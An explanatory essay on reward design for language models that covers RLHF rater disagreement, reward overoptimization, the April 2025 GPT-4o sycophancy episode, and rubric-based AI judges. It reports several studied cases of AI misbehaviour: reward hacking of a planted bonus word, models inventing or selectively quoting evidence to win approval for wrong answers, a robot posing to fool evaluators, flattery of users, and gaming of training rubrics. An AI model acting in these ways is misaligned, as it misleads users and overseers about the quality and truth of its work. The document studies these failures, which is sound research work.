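*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. It picked them for the quality of their writing, without checking whether they agreed with one another. At one stage, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data.

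When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects.

An agreement rate of 63% has at least two possible explanations. People may share the same standard but apply it carelessly, choosing the better reply about three times in four. Two such people would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, of pairs. Or people may judge carefully but want different things, so that on each pair three quarters firmly prefer one reply and a quarter firmly prefer the other, which gives the same rate. More data would correct for carelessness, but not for a real difference in what people want.

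Newer evidence suggests that people disagree a good deal even when there is a correct answer. In a 2024 experiment, described below, different people's verdicts on whether a program was correct had a correlation of 0.63. (On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 63%.) METR's maintainers likewise rejected many human-written patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

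Nevertheless, when Bai and colleagues trained the preference model on the helpfulness data alone, the gap between its scores for two replies very accurately predicted how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring one. But the crowdworkers often chose replies containing web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

In one test pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a search, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation but gets the number of electors wrong. The preference model strongly favoured the second. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so they were unlike the model-written text the preference model had been trained on. But a reader who didn't know the right number would probably have made the same choice.

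### Does the score measure helpfulness?

Psychologists say that an intelligence or personality test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to computer systems and divided it into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) restates mostly as short questions. The right-hand column below applies each component to a preference score that a developer calls "helpfulness".

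| Component | Question | For a preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since people usually prefer replies that help them |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant part of the concept? | Not the parts that raters can't see, such as a missing warning sign |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of pairs |
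| Discriminant validity | What else does it pick up? | Possibly length, confidence and flattery |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it ought to predict? | It should predict whether users solved their problems |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what we already know? | Adding a dangerous error to a reply should lower its score |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Training changes the replies in order to raise the score |

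Validity differs from reliability, which means getting the same result when a measurement is repeated. If raters always prefer the longer of two replies, their verdicts are perfectly reliable but provide very little information about helpfulness. Agreement rates measure something close to reliability, so raising agreement from 63% to 90% would not by itself make the score more valid.

A preference score measures tact better than it measures medical accuracy, because tact is partly a matter of how people react. When a single "helpfulness" score covers both, nobody can tell from the number which part went up.

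*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the framework to AI judges, explains that validity also comes in degrees and depends on how a measurement is used. A preference score might be good enough for choosing between two versions of a chatbot but not for training one. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems still give validity limited attention.

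### Slight preferences and urgent needs

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question briefly or in detail. The brief answer is better for 60% of users, by 1 unit of benefit. The other 40% need the detail, and a brief answer leaves them 5 units worse off. Compared with the detailed answer, the brief one changes the average benefit by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units, so the detailed answer does more good overall, assuming a unit means the same for everyone.

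If all users compare the two answers and pick the one that is better for them, the brief one wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then makes the chatbot brief. The comparisons record which answer each person chose but not how much the choice mattered to them, so collecting a million more only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

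This result depends on people always choosing what is better for them. If they instead choose with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, users with the slight preference pick the brief answer only 73% of the time, and those who need the detail almost never pick it. The brief answer then wins about 44% of comparisons, and its learned reward is 0.24 lower than the detailed answer's. The randomness in people's choices carries some information about how strongly they feel, which is lost when they always choose what is better for them. Real raters probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

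*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is unavailable to the preference model. In its example, a chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance of affording college.

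Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the learned ranking usually does match the average if hidden context shifts the value of each answer by independent random amounts from the same distribution. The grant breaks this condition because its value varies far more between students than the value of most other advice.

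They also work out that preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count instead of the average. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. This old voting rule has a strange consequence for reward design, which appears when a third, rambling answer is added to the example. Suppose the 60% rank the answers brief, detailed, rambling, and the 40% rank them detailed, rambling, brief.

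| Answer | Beats brief | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer now gets the highest reward, although no rater's preferences have changed and 60% still prefer the brief one. So the reward depends partly on which other answers were compared. Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. A rater who wants the brief answer to win could claim to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one.

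Sometimes the hidden context is the instructions given to the people comparing replies. In Anthropic's public data, half of the comparisons came from people asked to choose the more helpful reply, and half from people asked to choose the more harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested preference models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply in 4% of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness data in 52%, and one trained on both in 25%.

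They propose a preference model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people seem to disagree. A developer can then use the low end of the range as the reward. In one version, this cut the preference for harmful replies from 32% to 13% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The method might not favor answers that mention the Pell Grant, though, because people also disagree about those. Where possible, a simpler remedy is to give the preference model the missing context, as when a student mentions their family's income in the prompt.

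### Too much of a good score

Even if people's choices were a perfect guide, the network that predicts them would make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards exploiting those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the resulting harm. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large preference model in place of human raters. They trained smaller preference models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models' scores. They could check the large model's score, which they called the gold reward, at every stage.

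At first both scores rose. Then the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold reward levelled off and fell. The amount of optimisation is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original model. The simplest way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, and for that method the gold reward follows

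R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the preference model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 6 answers gives d = 1 and a gold reward of 0.75. The best of about 150 gives d = 2 and a reward of 1, the highest possible. The best of 22,000 gives d = 3 and only 0.75 again. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

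A little random error in the scores wouldn't produce this. If the errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, picking the highest score would sometimes select an answer that scored well by luck, but the true reward would still go up. A fall in true reward means that the errors are worse, or of a different kind, among the answers that score highest. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that the scores have to be reliable for whatever answers optimisation produces, so a good fit to existing labels isn't enough.

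Larger preference models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

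Bai and colleagues saw a similar divergence with real human choices. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

Some newer methods skip the separate preference model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

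*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a flaw in the score by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". Models that reason before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that don't, but both ended up using the word nearly all the time. Training without the planted flaw also increased engagement bait, which is text designed to keep the user talking.

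How far can more data postpone all this? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is smaller than log M, the policy could safely move further. If K is larger, extra optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as their experiments did, raises √log M by only about 40%.

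The theory treats training as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter preference model again stood in for people. The results clearly rule out improvement in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √log M from log M, which fitted slightly better in some of the tests with noisy choices. Under either formula, each further gain requires many times more comparisons than the last.

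### Convincing answers that are wrong

People can fairly easily catch an answer that fools only the preference model. It is more worrying if training against predicted approval produces answers that fool people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

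In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After the model was trained against a preference model based on ordinary chatbot comparisons, evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. Evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before the model's training and 70% afterwards. The trained model invented quotations or chose them selectively to support its wrong answers.

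In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness. The reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem, because Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

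Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questioned how much these results show about normal RLHF. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The preference model was not given the story at all, so it couldn't check answers against it. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little from training except how to sound right.

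Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, it learned very little and didn't start hacking the reward. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't redo the study with human evaluators. They also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off.

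Wen and colleagues produced models that misled people into real errors. Their experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, or of how much it does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead people exists and say it has already affected commercial products.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People often misjudge what a system did when they rate it. In a simulation from 2017, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle the hand looked like it was holding the ball. Training on their approval taught the robot to put its hand there instead of grasping the ball.

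Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that these evaluators valued grasping and were mistaken only about whether it had happened. If the designer knew what the evaluators believed, the designer could count their approval in favour of grasping instead of posing.

In their theory, the true value of a behaviour is a sum over its features, each weighted by how far it is present and how much the person likes it. The person's rating is the same sum, but it uses how far the person *believes* each feature is present. Suppose the frightened parent gives 5 to a reply that seems reassuring and complete but leaves out a warning sign. Taken at face value, the rating means the reply is worth 5. Suppose the parent also gives 1 to a reply that is equally reassuring but obviously incomplete. Reassurance is then worth 1 and completeness 4, so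 the first reply was really worth 1, because it was incomplete too.

This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. A parent who assumes that every reassuring reply is complete will never give the second rating, so nobody could tell how the 5 divides between the features. Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered when the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they see, cover every combination of features that can occur.

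The theory also requires the designer to know which features people care about and what they believed each time they gave feedback. No one knows these things exactly. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal workings of large language models might provide a good enough approximation, an idea they propose for later experiments.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over honesty or good advice. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

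OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give any reply. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect.

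OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

That trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it provided little independent confirmation. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will get more thumbs-up during training and also do better in the trial. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence from a different source. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over problems of this kind even when the metrics are good.

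OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is told that a flawed business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up at once and discover the flaws a year later. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and conceded that one default personality couldn't suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

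Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback from that of paid raters. A user who shares a business plan has a reason to want it praised, while a paid rater comparing two replies to it does not. The bias towards praise should therefore be weaker in paid raters, though they have other weaknesses, such as not knowing what the user needed.

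### What an imperfect reward can still do

Despite these faults, RLHF made language models much more useful. About 57% of the time, crowdworkers preferred responses from Anthropic's 2022 model to those from professional writers the company had hired to play the assistant. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this figure. The crowdworkers also came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training data, so some success with them was to be expected.

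Results on tests with known answers are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's two larger models improved on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when given no worked examples, and also on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The smaller models got worse. The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' reading experiment is another example. It came from a preference model trained on general chatbot comparisons, with no answer key.

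Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had reward functions, which they hid from the agents and used to measure performance. With 700 human comparisons, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the real reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on it directly, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for the steps that usually lead to success. Video games were harder, and in Qbert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

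Gao and colleagues' curves help explain why training on a flawed reward can improve a model so much. The gold reward rises before it falls, and a model that has only learned to imitate internet text has plenty of room to improve. Developers can stop while the gold reward is still rising, which is why DeepSeek used its preference model so briefly. They can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Anthropic did about once a week. Its crowdworkers rated the resulting models considerably higher.

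Fresh comparisons correct the network's mistakes about what raters prefer, but not the mistakes that raters share.

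## Rubrics and AI judges

People who compare two replies to the frightened parent have to weigh accuracy, warmth and length all at once. A rubric splits this judgement into weighted criteria, and a marker decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

Here w is a criterion's weight, c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ is the sum over all criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria there are.

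Training needs far more grades than people could supply, so an AI judge usually does the grading. This kind of feedback goes back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A language model compared pairs of replies using a short list of written principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of which reply was less harmful. Those principles applied to every conversation, whereas developers now often create a separate rubric for each prompt.

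### Marking the fever reply

Suppose a paediatrician writes a rubric for the fever reply, and an AI judge applies it to the calm, dismissive and frightening replies discussed earlier.

| Criterion | Weight | Calm | Dismissive | Frightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three warning signs | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to go to hospital now if any sign is present | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the parent's fear | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
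| Advises giving the child drinks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't promise that the child will be fine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is under 200 words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 20 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

The replies are ranked in the right order, but the dismissive one still earns three quarters of the marks, because points for brevity and politeness can make up for a missing instruction when the scores are added. Raising the weight of that instruction from 5 to 50 would cut the dismissive reply's score to 15/65, or 0.23.

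A fourth reply reads: "Your fear is understandable. Attend hospital immediately for impaired consciousness, increased work of breathing or a non-blanching rash. Otherwise maintain oral hydration. Outcomes vary." It meets all six criteria and scores 1.00, the same as the calm reply. But a parent at two in the morning may not know that a non-blanching rash is one that doesn't fade when pressed, and "outcomes vary" is frightening to read. The criteria covered whether the reply named the signs and acknowledged the fear, but not whether this parent would recognise the signs or feel less afraid.

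The paediatrician could add a criterion about plain language. The next reply might then be plain but mention that hospitals send most children home again, which could persuade the parent not to go. The designer's list of rules had the same problem, and marking each criterion separately makes it worse, because no single mark depends on how the sentences work together.

Alternatively, the judge could read the whole rubric and give the reply one overall mark. A good judge would mark down the jargon even though no criterion covers it. But the mark would then depend on the judge's own sense of a good reply, which the rubric was supposed to replace.

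### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both ways of marking on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, most of which had no answer that a simple program could check. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, working from a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. In one example, about a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic, the essential criteria are the right formula and the right first dose. A less important criterion is an explanation of why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first.

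The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO turned the marks into advantages as it does with a verifier. The team compared five kinds of reward:

| Reward | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| Explicit rubric | Marked each criterion, and the formula combined the marks |
| Implicit rubric | Read all the criteria and gave one mark from 1 to 10 |
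| General rubric | Marked the same four criteria for every question |
| Direct score | Gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric |
| Reference score | Gave a mark from 1 to 10 after comparing the answer with the reference |

The implicit rubric did best overall, though its advantage over the reference score was small. Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 24% to about 31%.

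Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, which helps show where the improvement came from.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Reference score | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

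Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to direct scoring raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. The AI-written rubrics matched the human ones only when the AI had a good answer to work from, so their quality depended partly on that answer. Removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common errors made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which errors another model will make.

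The general rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question. One of its four criteria is that the response "is genuinely helpful for their situation", and applying it requires already knowing what would help. Gunjal and colleagues want criteria that a marker can apply without specialist knowledge, a standard close to the definition of codifiable. A rubric for a single question can get closer to that standard because someone has already worked out what a helpful answer contains.

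Half of the medical questions were about diagnosis and only 1.9% were about medical ethics, so many of the criteria were closer to an answer key than to a judgement about tact. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in training and also judged the HealthBench answers, and no person assessed what the trained models wrote. The result on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more reliable, because answers are scored against an answer key.

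Rubrics also helped weaker judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it scored answers directly. Across four judges, scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and from 22.0% to 25.4% without, so rubrics narrowed the spread only slightly. In a separate test, rubrics made judges of every size better at telling a doctor-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy. This task is probably easier than choosing between two answers when neither was deliberately worsened.

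Rubrics are useful even where an answer key exists, because they can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

### What AI judges like

A model trained on rewards from an AI judge learns that judge's preferences. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took good research papers, removed one section from each, and asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, to write a replacement. The same two models then compared the replacements with the original sections, with each pair shown in both orders to control for order effects. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

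Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each missing section, the machine-written version won every time. The rubrics listed claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so a section that summarised the entire paper did very well, while the human-written sections lost marks for details left out on purpose. Splitting a judgement into criteria seems to favour coverage, because it is much easier to list what a text should include than what it should omit. A rubric for the fever reply could go wrong in the same way, by rewarding an exhaustive list of warning signs.

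The judges might have been right that the models write better. The paper assumes that the published sections are better, though it offers some indirect support for this, described below.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges of fiction with professional screenwriters, who chose the better story in each of 500 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriters on 60% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The order of the stories also affected the AI verdicts. While preparing training data, the team kept only the pairs on which Gemini agreed with the human verdict in both orders, which left about 1,400 of more than 4,000. A judge choosing at random each time would have agreed in both orders on about a quarter of the pairs.

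AI judges also tend to reward length. In early trials for *Aligning Autoresearch*, models with no word limit wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. AI judges also fail to mark down other oddities, such as unusually long sentences. One model's sentences averaged 13 words before it was trained on rubric scores for fiction and 27 afterwards, compared with 17 in the human text. The researchers then added a reward from a short program that compared features such as sentence length with those of the human text. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score didn't change.

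### Criteria learned from expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* tried to correct the judge's taste without new human ratings. It assumed that sections from good published papers are better than a model's attempts at the same sections, and looked for criteria that would rank them that way. One language model wrote rubrics from a set of instructions, and another revised the instructions after seeing where the rubrics had favoured the machine-written text. On papers not used in the revisions, the human sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's before the instructions were revised and 2.8 points higher afterwards.

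The criteria changed a good deal during development, and the final ones rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. Under these criteria, human sections scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's for well-written papers but only 0.37 higher for poorly written ones. This is some evidence that the rubrics measure quality and not just whether a person wrote the text.

The team then used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on three kinds of writing. In the scores below, the human text is set at 10.

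| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The first round of training on research papers shows how a model can satisfy criteria without getting better at the task. The model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors' score. On new rubrics aimed at its remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0 after. A second round of training brought that score back up. The 9.6 in the table is the model's lowest score on three successive sets of rubrics.

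The authors also compared the model's writing before and after training without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained version 16 times to 2 for sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 for stories. The samples are small and the authors had designed the method, though they are well placed to judge a missing section of their own paper.

If a model someday writes a better section than the expert's original, a method that always ranks the expert's version higher will search for criteria that penalize whatever made the model's version better.

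*Rewarding Creativity* instead trained the judge to predict expert preferences. The judge compares two stories in writing, on matters such as plot and originality, before giving a verdict. It agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3% of the test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary preference model of the same size. The paper is inconsistent about where the training preferences came from. The main text describes a large set from screenwriters, plus verdicts on which several language models agreed, but an appendix attributes the preferences to language models.

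The team used this judge to train a story-writing model and asked human annotators to compare its stories with others on 300 new prompts. The annotators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59% of the time, preferred Gemini's 25% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred its stories to those of a version trained the same way but with the ordinary preference model. So increasing agreement from 54% to 68% produced stories that people noticeably liked more, even though the judge was still wrong about nearly a third of pairs.

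### Changing the criteria during training

Most people can recognise a good story more easily than they can write one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested whether the same is true of language models. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the winners to single, unselected stories more than half the time, and more often when the small model had more stories to choose from. The small model could therefore learn something from its own judgement, at least until it could write as well as it judged.

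Training on a fixed rubric raised the reward steadily but did not consistently improve the stories. To find out why, the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on the chosen criterion for all 200 steps of training, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

Motwani and colleagues add a new criterion every 100 steps, before training on the older ones does much harm. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the others split the rest equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. It compares eight stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's mark is the share of the other seven that it beats. Because the marks are relative, the stories can't all reach full marks, as they can with absolute scores.

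GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for training on a fixed rubric. Three other orderings of the criteria worked at least as well on this test, so changing the criteria seems to matter more than their order. Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the result confirms that the stories improved but not that changing the criteria was the reason.

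The same method raised HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Pairwise comparisons made much less difference here than they did for stories. Replacing them with absolute marks cut the win rate for stories from 73.9% to 55.7%, but cut the HealthBench gain only to 13.4%. The researchers explain that a health criterion such as listing every side effect is nearly a matter of fact, so a judge can mark a response without comparing it with another, while whether a story has a clear plot is easier to judge next to another story. The health task therefore seems closer to a verifiable goal than the story task, although both use rubrics and AI judges.

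### Criteria from the request or a reference answer

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from the writing request. Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges those that overlap into 5 to 8, and describes what each level of performance looks like. Without merging, a quality that appears under three names would count three times in the sum. The writing model also receives the rubric before it starts writing.

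On WritingBench, a test of 1,000 writing requests, the smaller model rose from 0.681 to 0.863, while a version with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step reached only 0.766. Most of the improvement came from imitating good examples that Qwen3-32B had written and selected, which brought the model to 0.816. Reinforcement learning on rubric marks added the last 0.047. The average mark from four human experts, who didn't know which model had written each text, rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for a larger one. The experts used the same criteria as the AI judges, so their marks are good evidence that the texts met the criteria but weaker evidence that these were the right criteria.

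In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train without a judge. GPT-4o-mini writes reference answers in advance, picks out important keywords, and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The content score depends on how many keywords appear in the same order as in the reference. Suppose the calm fever reply is the reference, with the keywords "hospital", "wake", "breathe" and "rash". The dismissive reply contains the last three in the right order and scores 3/4. The frightening reply contains all four and scores 1, the same as the calm one. Jiang and colleagues say the keywords capture tone implicitly, which seems doubtful in a case like this.

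Their method nevertheless beat a rubric judge on average across five instruction-following tests, by 31.1 to 28.3 with a small model and 39.8 to 37.2 with a larger one. It also takes almost no computation, since an ordinary program can match keywords. The method may succeed partly because it imitates a strong model's answers. These are usually decent, so a smaller model that learns to cover the same points in a similar format will generally improve.

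The fever rubric also let minor virtues make up for a fatal omission. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), who train a model to write small web applications, avoid this in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* by applying the rubric only to applications that work. An application in the wrong format, or with errors in its source code, gets 0. One that fails when it runs gets 0.1. A working application gets a rubric score above 0.2 and up to 1, depending on how many required functions are missing and how serious the faults are. When a bad application fails a criterion, the training also puts up to three times as much weight on the lines of code that probably caused the failure.

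The method raised the share of tests passed on one benchmark from about 27% to 41%. A designer could score the fever reply in a similar way, giving 0.1 to any reply that omits the hospital instruction and scoring warmth only in the others. The dismissive reply would then get 0.1 instead of 0.75. Someone still has to decide which failures belong in the first stage.

### Who supplies the standard

Calling all of these methods "rubric rewards" hides a large difference in where their idea of a good answer comes from.

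| Method | Source of the standard | Who or what marks in training | Human assessment of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Reference answers, which an AI turns into criteria | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | A general list of criteria from the researchers | A frozen copy of the model | Three professional annotators, on stories |
| *Writer-R1* | An AI's reading of each request | Qwen3-32B | Four experts, using the same criteria as the AI judges |
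| *Aligning Autoresearch* | Published work by good writers | A larger Qwen model | The authors, in small blind comparisons |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Preferences of screenwriters and language models | A specially trained judge | Annotators, on 300 prompts |
| *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* | GPT-4o-mini's own answers | A program | Not part of the main tests |
| *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* | Human knowledge of what an application needs | An AI that inspects the code | Not part of the main tests |

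Most of these methods still rely on human judgement for at least part of the standard, but people usually supply it before training starts, which makes the process cheaper. A written list of criteria is also easier to inspect than a preference model. A paediatrician who reads the fever rubric can see that it doesn't require plain language, but couldn't tell what was missing from a preference model by looking at its score.

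### Whether rubrics make judged goals verifiable

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of their formula, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that decides whether the answer is correct. But the formula doesn't specify how c gets its value. If the only criterion is "the reply is helpful", the formula still works and the goal is no more verifiable than before. Rubrics make a judged goal more verifiable to the extent that each criterion is easier to check than the whole and the criteria together capture what people wanted. The medical experiments give some reason to think the first condition can be met, but the replacement sections that beat the originals give some reason to doubt the second.

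The judge also limits what training can achieve, because training can't reliably reward a quality the judge doesn't notice. In the Wikipedia experiment, the trained model reached only 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. The researchers partly blamed a judge too weak to tell good articles from mediocre ones. But the limit is higher than the quality of what the model normally writes. Motwani and colleagues used no judge stronger than the original model in training, and professional readers still preferred the result.

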